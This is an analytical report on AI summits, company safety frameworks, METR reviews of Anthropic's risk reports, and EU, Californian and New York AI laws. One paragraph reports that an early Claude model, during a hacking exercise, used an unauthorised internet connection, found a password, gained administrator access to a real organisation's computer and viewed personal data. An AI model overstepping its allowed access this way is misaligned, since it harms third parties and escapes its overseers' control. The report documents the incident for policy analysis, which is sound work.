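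Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different explanation in a public reply that appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He said the company wanted to focus on cyberdefence until it had stronger safeguards, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead over its competitors. He presented this as part of a "race to the top", in which a leading company raises standards by showing that responsible development is possible.

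Amodei was defending his company against criticism, so his account is not neutral. Mowshowitz accepted that the delay was costly but suspected that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of the decisions Amodei listed. A company that released a tool for breaking into most of the world's computers would also risk lawsuits, lost customers and government intervention. Any of these risks could have caused the same delay even without the Seoul summit. The summits may have made such caution seem more normal, but it is impossible to know what companies would have done in 2026 without them.

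### What METR could and could not confirm

Anthropic's framework now provides for regular risk reports, and METR reviewed two sections of the August 2026 edition. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

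The reviewers worked only from an internal version of the report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion but could not check the evidence itself. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or stop its publication, but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even this limited access was useful, because examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

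For the second review, Anthropic gave METR much more access. Researchers studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

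METR also found that the public report understated how much Anthropic's work was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted some of the details, which limited what METR could publish. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

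The threshold was open to interpretation. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, read the same findings and thought Anthropic had already crossed its line for "dramatic acceleration", Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outside reviewers can settle such questions only if the company defines its thresholds precisely and lets them see the relevant data.

### Models that stay inside the company

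In July 2026, Anthropic was keeping its strongest model for internal use and judged it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The Bletchley testing statement offers little protection in such cases because it covers tests before and after release, and a company may never release an internal model. The Seoul commitments leave checks during training to each company, so OpenAI's rule for "Critical" models is stricter than either text.

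Models can cause harm before anyone has to decide whether to release them. In January 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real organisation's computer during a hacking exercise, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. The exercise had gone wrong, and the model tried eight times to abandon it. The model then used an internet connection it was not supposed to have, found a password, gained administrator access and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic concluded that the model had mistaken the computer for part of the exercise. A government test shortly before the model's release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

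METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month, with the companies' cooperation. METR (2026) later concluded that regular assessments of a whole company were a much more promising way to find such risks than checks on one model at its release. No summit text has asked developers to allow such company-wide assessments.

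## How summit language entered law and technical standards

No summit has produced a technical standard, but the main promise companies made in Seoul was to publish a safety framework, and California has legally required the largest developers to do so since January 2026. New York's version of this requirement takes effect in January 2027. In the EU, a framework is part of the code of practice that most leading developers use to comply with the AI Act. The Seoul summit's influence on these rules was probably indirect, because the people who wrote them mostly followed what companies were already doing.

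### From company policy to legal duty

The idea of a safety framework took two years to move from company policy to statute. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and British officials listed the same approach among their safety practices a month later. Sixteen companies promised frameworks in Seoul in May 2024. The EU published its code in July 2025, and California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) that September. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026.

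| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; only those with revenue over $500 million need a framework | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
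| What the framework must contain | Risk tiers, safeguards for each tier, trigger points for tests, forecasts, responsibilities | Thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security, incident response, internal governance | The same subjects, "in detail" |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The state attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue |
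| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Status | AI Act duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |

The laws now influence company frameworks in turn. In November 2025, METR published a template framework based mainly on the EU code, and to a lesser extent on existing company policies and SB 53 (METR, 2025). A company could adapt it for both the EU and California. METR warned that the template might not fully comply with either jurisdiction's rules and did not claim that it would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

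### The EU code of practice

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the instruction to write a safety framework comes from the Act's Code of Practice. Independent experts led the drafting of the code over nine months, and nearly 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

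The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires more than the Seoul commitments did. A signatory has to state at which points in a model's development it will run tests, which safeguards apply at each risk tier and who is responsible for them. It also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. For example, a company that expected to reach the next tier of biological risk in eight months would have to tell the regulator, which could then ask whether the safeguards would be ready by then.

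Signatories must finalize the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and explain every revision in a changelog. They send the framework to the AI Office but publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code therefore requires less disclosure than the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to publish the full document. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

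The experts who led the drafting worried about enforcement. They had assumed that the safety chapter would apply to five to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and recruit as aggressively as Britain's institute, which had hired from leading developers despite having no regulation to enforce.

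### California's SB 53

SB 53 was California's second attempt. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required safety protocols before training, a way to shut models down and outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for the narrower SB 53. The final law has no ban and no audit requirement, though CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that one draft still required annual audits from 2030.

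The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes the bill as a transparency law that avoids "dictating safety standards". Even so, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It must also publish a report, including summaries of its risk assessments, before or when it releases each new frontier model.

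The duties cover some risks largely missing from the summit texts. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks or violations.

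The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum would be $600 million, 600 times California's limit for a single violation. California's justice department expected to need eight new staff, at about $2 million a year, to enforce the state's law and handle its other duties under it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York began with a much stricter bill. As introduced in 2025, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6453* would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It would also have required developers to pay for an independent audit every year, record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and write safety protocols specific enough for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed them.

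The maximum penalties fell at each stage. The first version set them at 5% of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models for a first violation, and 15% for later ones. A company that had spent $1 billion would have faced maximums of $50 million and $150 million. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 lowered the maximums to $10 million and $30 million, and the final law lowered them to $1 million and $3 million.

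Hochul had signed the first law on condition that legislators amend it. She objected in a memorandum that the law imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed the ban on deployment and copied California's requirements for frameworks.

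New York is still stricter than California in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report most critical incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must register with the new state office and pay towards its costs, and the office can write further rules.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also defines "deploy", which the Seoul companies left undefined. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A public release like Google's "experimental" launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably count as deployment, so the report would be due the same day. A company could still argue that it was mainly gathering feedback to evaluate the model.

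Both state laws could be short-lived, because in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. Cooley still advised companies to keep complying unless Congress or the courts acted.

### What became of the promise on thresholds

The table compares the Seoul commitments on thresholds, and on what follows if safeguards fail, with the matching legal clauses.

| Seoul commitments | EU code | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
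|---|---|---|
| Each company sets its own thresholds | Kept | Kept |
| A threshold marks intolerable risk | Sharpened: tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond the model's current level | Changed: a threshold identifies capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines |
| The company explains how it chose them | Kept: it must describe and justify its criteria | Kept loosely: it describes its approach to defining them |
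| Governments and other trusted outsiders contribute | Weakened: the company states whether outside input influences its decisions | Dropped for setting thresholds; the company describes how it uses outside assessors |
| Thresholds align with international agreements | No matching clause | Replaced: the company describes how it incorporates national and international standards |
| No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | Kept: the company proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable | Dropped |

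The American laws are more precise than the Seoul text about the harm they aim to prevent. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the laws list, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

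But the American thresholds work differently from those agreed in Seoul, which marked the point where a company had to reduce the risk or stop. In California and New York, a threshold helps to identify a model that could be dangerous, and the company's own framework determines what happens next. If tests showed that a new model could guide a science graduate through making a virus and no safeguard worked, the Seoul commitments and the EU code would both rule out release, but the American laws would do so only if the company's framework did.

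Companies can also change their frameworks. New York requires developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but not to get official approval. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. A company risks a fine if it breaks such a promise while it is still in its framework, but not if it withdraws the promise first. The laws therefore make existing promises more credible but give cautious lawyers a reason to recommend weaker ones.

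The companies' frameworks were weak to begin with. Stelling and colleagues warned that without more specific binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders had little basis for judging whether companies' practices were adequate. The American laws make the commitments binding but not much more specific. Legislators had little to copy because governments had never produced the shared thresholds they planned in Seoul.

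### Did the Seoul summit cause these laws?

The EU would have adopted the AI Act without the summits. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the Council of the EU gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. The approved text already included the duties for general-purpose models.

The Seoul summit could have influenced the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, because experts drafted the code afterwards. The AI Act requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when codes are drawn up, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* acknowledges such approaches and industry practice as influences. The code's safety chapter closely follows the sequence of the Seoul commitments, from assessing risk and setting thresholds to choosing safeguards and deciding whether to proceed. But the same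 sequence appears in company frameworks from 2023, and the chapter's recitals do not mention Seoul.

The wording of the thresholds seems to come more from company practice than from the Seoul text. The EU code requires companies to define tiers by a model's capabilities and makes estimates of risk optional, and the American clauses also refer to capabilities, whereas the Seoul text allowed companies to use any of several measures. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), capability thresholds had become the most common kind in company frameworks, even though capabilities are only a proxy for risk. The drafters may have chosen capability thresholds because companies were already using them.

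In California, the legislative record credits the governor's expert group. The Secure AI Project, one of three campaign groups that sponsored the bill, argued alongside its allies that the duty to publish a framework was "in line with voluntary commitments that companies have already made". They did not say which commitments they meant, but the likely candidates are those made in Seoul and those made to the White House in 2023. SB 1047 is stronger evidence that California would have acted without the summit, because it was introduced in February 2024, three months before the Seoul meeting.

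New York's law has the most explicit link to company frameworks. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, opens with ten findings, none of which mentions a summit. The eighth states that the major developers have already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information. Most of the final text came from California, whose governor had promoted SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

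The strongest argument for the summit's influence is that it affected the laws indirectly. Most of the published frameworks appeared only after Seoul, and New York legislators would have found it harder to describe an industry practice if only the three earlier companies had followed it. The wider practice also made the laws easier to defend. SB 53's supporters told legislators that its requirements were minimal compared with what large companies were already doing. The summit, the approaching EU rules and pressure from customers probably all helped make that argument possible.

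South Korea hosted the summit, and its AI Basic Act resembles the Seoul commitments, but too generally to show that one led to the other. The act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of systems above a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It does not require a published framework or risk thresholds, which were the distinctive parts of the Seoul commitments.

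### What the standards bodies have written

None of the four summits has produced a technical standard. The closest result is the government institutes' guidance on testing, which no recognised standards body has adopted. The existing standards come from bodies that had begun work on AI before the first summit, and they mostly deal with other problems:

- **ISO and IEC**, the main international bodies, have published ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation should manage its AI work and ISO/IEC 23894 on managing AI risks. Both apply to AI in general.
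- **CEN and CENELEC**, their European counterparts, have concentrated on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Their standard on quality management, EN 18286, belongs to this work.
- **ETSI**, the European telecommunications standards body, has published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems.

A developer could use these documents to assign responsibilities or protect a model from theft. But a laboratory could not learn from them how to measure whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, or which result should prevent the model's release. For now, the EU's code of practice has to provide that guidance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the code's safety chapter might indicate the practices that will shape global expectations, and the experts who led the drafting hoped it would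 become a starting point for global standards.

A good technical standard could gain legal force fairly quickly. In California and New York, a large developer's framework must describe how it incorporates national and international standards. The EU code's recitals allow signatories to rely on international standards that cover the code's provisions. If ISO adopted a method for uplift trials, a large developer in New York would have to address it in its framework, though it would not necessarily have to use the method. A vague answer would be easy to spot.

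### What the Oxford comparison found missing

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025), a University of Oxford memo, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with the main international standards on risk management. It found that each kind of document lacks much of what the other provides.

The frameworks mostly leave out the reasoning that connects a test result to a risk. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but most company frameworks do not define risk. If a model answers 80% of a set of virology questions correctly, a reader cannot tell from the framework how much more likely an attack has become or how many people it might kill.

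Companies also rarely justify where they set their thresholds. Anthropic was among the most explicit, saying it had loosely based its safety levels on the American government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It is also unclear whether the same tier at one company means the same risk in different fields. A company's top tier for biological weapons might represent a greater or smaller danger than its top tier for automated AI research.

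Another weakness is that some companies decide how thoroughly to test a new model by comparing it with an earlier one. A medical device maker can also reuse the risk analysis of a similar device, but ISO 14971 requires it to examine systematically how the differences between the devices could create hazards. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether AI companies do this. This check matters because a model that looks like a small upgrade may have gained a new ability.

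The standards, by contrast, set out a careful process but contain little about frontier AI. General standards such as ISO 31000 rarely include outside testing of a model, or early tests that take few resources and trigger a fuller evaluation when they show warning signs. Some frameworks include both. The standards also change slowly. ISO reviews its documents every five years, so ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, a month before GPT-4, is not due for review until 2028.

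Ziosi and colleagues recommended combining the two. A future standard would keep the companies' capability thresholds and safeguards, but require a company to justify each threshold, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and assess the risk both before and after adding safeguards. The second assessment matters because choosing safeguards is a separate decision from judging whether they are good enough for release.

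The comparison relied on published documents, and the researchers acknowledged that companies may do some of the missing work internally. Three of the researchers, including Gealy, work at SaferAI, which found many of the same gaps when it scored the frameworks, so the two studies are not fully independent. The findings are still useful to a standards committee because they identify specific clauses it could write now.

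### The 2026 G7 summit and the standards offer

The latest chance for governments to agree on standards came at the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026. The French hosts invited executives from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and other companies, and the leaders discussed regulation and infrastructure with them over lunch. Two weeks later, Tom Wheeler argued in a Brookings article that the G7 should accept an offer on AI standards but make it enforceable (listed in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

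The summit did not turn the offer into a standard. The leaders adopted nine declarations. Their clearest commitments on AI concerned children and included chatbots that adapt their language to a user's age and joint action against AI-generated sexual abuse material. The other AI discussions covered supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. In May, ministers had updated the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct, but the leaders' texts did not mention it.

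The G7 would struggle to meet Wheeler's condition because it has no power to fine companies. Its members would have to write an agreed standard into their own laws or ask a recognised body to adopt it. The United States would matter most, but its government rejects global governance of AI.

Other forums are also competing for the work. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that sets technical standards, held a workshop on AI benchmarking in Geneva, where a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating foundation models. If the American, European and Chinese efforts develop separately, a developer may face several incompatible tests for the same danger.

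## Who took part and who was left out

Governments of 28 countries endorsed the first summit text in 2023, and 90 endorsed the latest in 2026. About half of the UN's member states have never signed one. The safety promises became vaguer as more countries signed. This only partly supports defenders of small meetings, who see a connection, because the American government and the hosts' priorities also changed over the same period.

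### Counting the signatures

The table counts the UN member states on the lists published by the UK government, the Australian Government, the Prime Minister of Canada and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). It leaves out the Vatican, the EU and other organisations that signed.

| Text | UN members | Share of 193 | Africa (of 54) | Latin America and Caribbean (of 33) | China | United States |
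|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | 14.5% | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | 10 | 5.2% | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | 14.0% | 3 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 57 | 29.5% | 7 | 4 | Yes | No |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 90 | 46.6% | 12 | 13 | Yes | Yes |

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African signatories at Bletchley, and Brazil and Chile the only Latin American ones. The signatories resolved to broaden their cooperation to "further countries", but the ministers' list in Seoul had one fewer country. Mexico and New Zealand had joined, while Brazil, China and Ireland had dropped out. The ten leaders in Seoul promised to "actively include" a wide range of stakeholders, though none of the ten represented an African or Latin American country.

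The large increases in signatories came in Paris and New Delhi. In total, 97 UN members have endorsed at least one of the texts and 96 have endorsed none, including 39 African countries and 19 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Nigeria signed at the first three summits and South Africa signed in Paris, but neither is on the New Delhi list. Only 18 countries signed at all four summits, or 19 counting New Zealand, which signed the Bletchley Declaration late.

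These counts give Monaco the same weight as India. By population, the Bletchley group was much less exclusive, because China, India, the United States and Indonesia alone have over 40% of the world's people. A signature also does not show that a country influenced the text. For example, the countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration after the summit could not change it.

The Global Partnership on AI has 46 members, or 24% of the UN's membership. In 2024 its members called for a more diverse membership with a focus on low- and middle-income countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The two countries that have joined since then, Malta and Saudi Arabia, are high-income.

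### The UN advisory body's count

The best-known figure on exclusion comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts whom the Secretary-General appointed in October 2023. The body checked which countries were parties to seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Three came from the summits or the Partnership: the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement and a 2022 declaration by the Partnership's ministers. The other four were the OECD principles, the G20 principles, a statement by G7 ministers, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

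They found that 118 countries, or 61% of UN members, were parties to none of the seven:

| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven |
|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |

The seven members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were parties to all seven initiatives. No other country could have been, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. The count of 118 countries that were parties to none is more informative, since joining any one of the seven would have kept a country out of that group. But the experts left out UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics and two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI, so these 118 countries had not been absent from every international agreement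 on AI.

The count is also out of date. In 2024 only six African countries belonged to any of the seven initiatives, but 15 have now signed at least one summit text. At least nine of the 48 excluded African countries must therefore have signed in Paris or New Delhi.

### Civil society, workers and companies

Adding countries does not satisfy critics who object to the absence of trade unions and campaign groups. Days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 unions, civil society organisations and experts sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity that had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. They also said it focused too much on remote dangers when people were already losing jobs or loans because of automated decisions. They acknowledged that some civil society groups had contributed, but called this involvement selective and limited.

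British officials had deliberately left bias and job losses to other forums, which confirms the letter's complaint about the subjects covered. Its complaint about influence is harder to check. The summit's organisers did not publish a record of who argued for what, so nobody can tell how the texts would have differed if more unions had attended.

The Paris summit went furthest in giving organisations outside government a formal role. The list in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) includes the European consumer organisation BEUC, the Center for Democracy and Technology, two academic institutions and the AI company Hugging Face. It includes no trade unions, although the future of work was one of the summit's main priorities. In New Delhi, the published endorsements came only from governments and two intergovernmental organisations.

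Accounts of what civil society gained in New Delhi are mixed. Bhatia and colleagues welcomed the companies' promise on languages, but many had hoped the summit would stop a handful of American and Chinese companies from keeping most of AI's benefits. Some who wanted a real shift in how the world governs AI left with mixed feelings, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

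Critics who think companies have too much influence at the summits can point to the second day at Bletchley, when Inflection AI, a start-up, took part in the statement on safety testing but Brazil, India and Kenya did not. There is good reason to invite companies, because only they can promise to test or withhold their own models. The danger is that they also shape what counts as keeping the promise, as they did in Seoul, where each company could set its own thresholds.

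A UN forum can have the same problem. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union launched a commission of about 44 heads of state, UN officials and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the commission had no members from civil society or academia. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed an open letter of protest, argued that groups working with vulnerable people are the first to hear about abuses of AI. The commission's task is to widen access to AI, not to regulate it, so the omission matters less for safety standards than a similar one at a summit would.

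### China's record

Sunak's decision to invite China was contentious in Britain. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, urged him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that the Chinese government saw AI as a means of state control and would not keep to what it agreed. Sunak replied that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power.

China accepted its invitation to the 2023 UK summit and endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. A photograph in The Star's *UK, US, China sign AI safety pledge at UK summit* (2023) shows its vice minister Wu Zhaohui speaking in the opening plenary. In Seoul, China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join their agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). China signed the Paris summit's statement, although the United States did not, and both countries endorsed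 the New Delhi declaration.

Truss's prediction is almost impossible to test because the Declaration required so little that China could hardly break it. The two texts that both the United States and China endorsed, at Bletchley and in New Delhi, contain no threshold or deadline for developers. The United States also endorsed the more specific texts, on testing at Bletchley and thresholds in Seoul, but China did not. This suggests that the two governments could agree only on general language, though there are too few texts to be sure.

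Chatham House argues that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both the United States and China at present. It says the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI companies through a treaty, because it is home to many of the largest ones and can regulate them itself if it chooses. China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

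### Whether small meetings agree on more

The case for small meetings rests partly on how few countries build frontier AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to a UN scientific panel whose findings Tanner and colleagues summarise. An agreement between those two governments could in principle cover most frontier development. Adding more governments means accommodating more interests, and a text that needs everyone's consent can be no stronger than the most reluctant signatory will accept.

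The summits only partly support this. The weakest safety texts have the longest lists of signatories, but the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement had almost the same number, 28 and 27, and only the ministers in Seoul planned shared thresholds and named specific dangerous capabilities. China's absence may have helped them, as may the six months they had to build on the first summit.

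Comparing two texts from the same summit is a fairer test, because they share a host, date and political climate. At Bletchley, the smaller group of ten countries and the EU was more specific. It backed outside testing, while the larger group of 28 agreed only on general aims. In Seoul, the larger group was more specific, since the ten leaders left the details to the 27 ministers. Bletchley supports the argument for small meetings, but Seoul shows that a group of nearly 30 can agree on concrete plans if its members want to.

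The American government and the hosts' priorities had also changed by the Paris summit. The Paris text was vague about safety even though the United States refused to sign it, so American reluctance cannot fully explain the vagueness. The hosts' priorities probably mattered at least as much.

It is also unclear why the newcomers would have opposed stricter limits on frontier models. Few of them have a company that builds such models, so the limits would do them little direct harm. Some groups in developing countries want firmer rules than the summits produced. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission from civil society organisations, asked governments to agree on "AI red lines", meaning uses and practices too dangerous to accept. New participants more plausibly competed for time on the agenda than blocked safety measures. That would be an argument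 for running a small safety track beside a broader one, rather than for keeping most countries out.

A small group will also miss some problems. A meeting of American, European and Chinese officials, for example, might never have noticed that safeguards were weak in Swahili, as the safety institutes found. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI argued more broadly that rules have to be global to prevent a "race to the bottom" on safety and to detect incidents that cross borders.

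### The UN Global Dialogue and its scientific panel

The same advisory body recommended two universal alternatives in 2024, a regular policy dialogue and an independent scientific panel. The General Assembly created the dialogue by consensus in August 2025, and its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Donmez (2026) reported in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* that one of the co-chairs gave a figure of 170 at the time.

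Even the lower figure equals 84% of the UN's membership, far above New Delhi's 47%. But attending a discussion does not commit a government to anything. The Paris summit drew participants from more than 100 countries, yet only 57 UN members signed its statement.

The Dialogue did not produce a safety standard. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of its four themes, but the co-chairs' conclusions, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces, concern other matters. They saw agreement emerging that:

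- AI holds great promise, provided governments weigh it against the risks and build countries' capacity as well as their access
- gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can benefit
- human rights, and children in particular, need protection
- no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone

None of these conclusions specifies how a developer should test a model or when to withhold it. Even the agreement on human rights was weaker than it appears. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal commentary, found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law in their statements, while the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights. According to the commentary, access to AI was the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue might produce commitments.

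Stokel-Walker reported that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, called agreement among 193 countries "almost impossible". She told governments not to wait for it before protecting children from AI, and pointed to the coalitions that had led the way on climate change and human rights. On her account, small groups and universal forums can complement each other.

The Dialogue's future is uncertain. A second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the General Assembly had authorised no sessions after that one. The scientific panel has a three-year term. The United States took part in Geneva at working level, sending a White House adviser who stressed AI adoption and economic growth.

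The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. Its preliminary report, published a week before the Dialogue, covers subjects including economics, democracy and child safety, a wider range than the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. Like the International AI Safety Report, it makes no policy recommendations, which the co-chairs feared would politicise its evidence. The two reports overlap heavily on frontier AI, so the panel's main advantage is its mandate from the whole UN membership.

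### What governments and others wanted from the Dialogue

A six-month consultation before the UN Global Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a UN press release. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI.

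The result fits the change in the summits' agenda, and it suggests that a more inclusive meeting of governments would spend less time on severe risks. But respondents could select up to four themes for urgent action from a list, as the form reproduced in the OECD's reply (2026) shows. A government could choose both capacity-building and safety, so the ranking measures how often each group picked a theme, not how strongly anyone felt about it. Those who picked "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" may have been thinking of fraud or biased software rather than biological weapons.

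The two priorities also overlap in practice. A health ministry that wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Yoruba needs people who speak the language, can design a test and have enough computing power to run it. Without them, the ministry has to rely on the developer's claims or on tests that foreigners designed for other languages.

In 2024 the advisory body also proposed an exchange that would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems, and identify where new standards were needed. It had counted 117 AI standards from the main international bodies by mid-2024, and found that they had no agreed definitions of terms such as "safety" and "fairness". The exchange could stop two countries from using the same word for different tests, but it would not set how safe a model has to be.

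### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built an alternative. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

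The organisation's founding membership was only one country larger than the Bletchley list, so it is not yet more universal than the first summit. It has more than three times as many African countries as the summit did, but no Western country has joined. Its members include governments that have endorsed none of the summit texts, among them Belarus, Laos, Pakistan, Venezuela and Vietnam.

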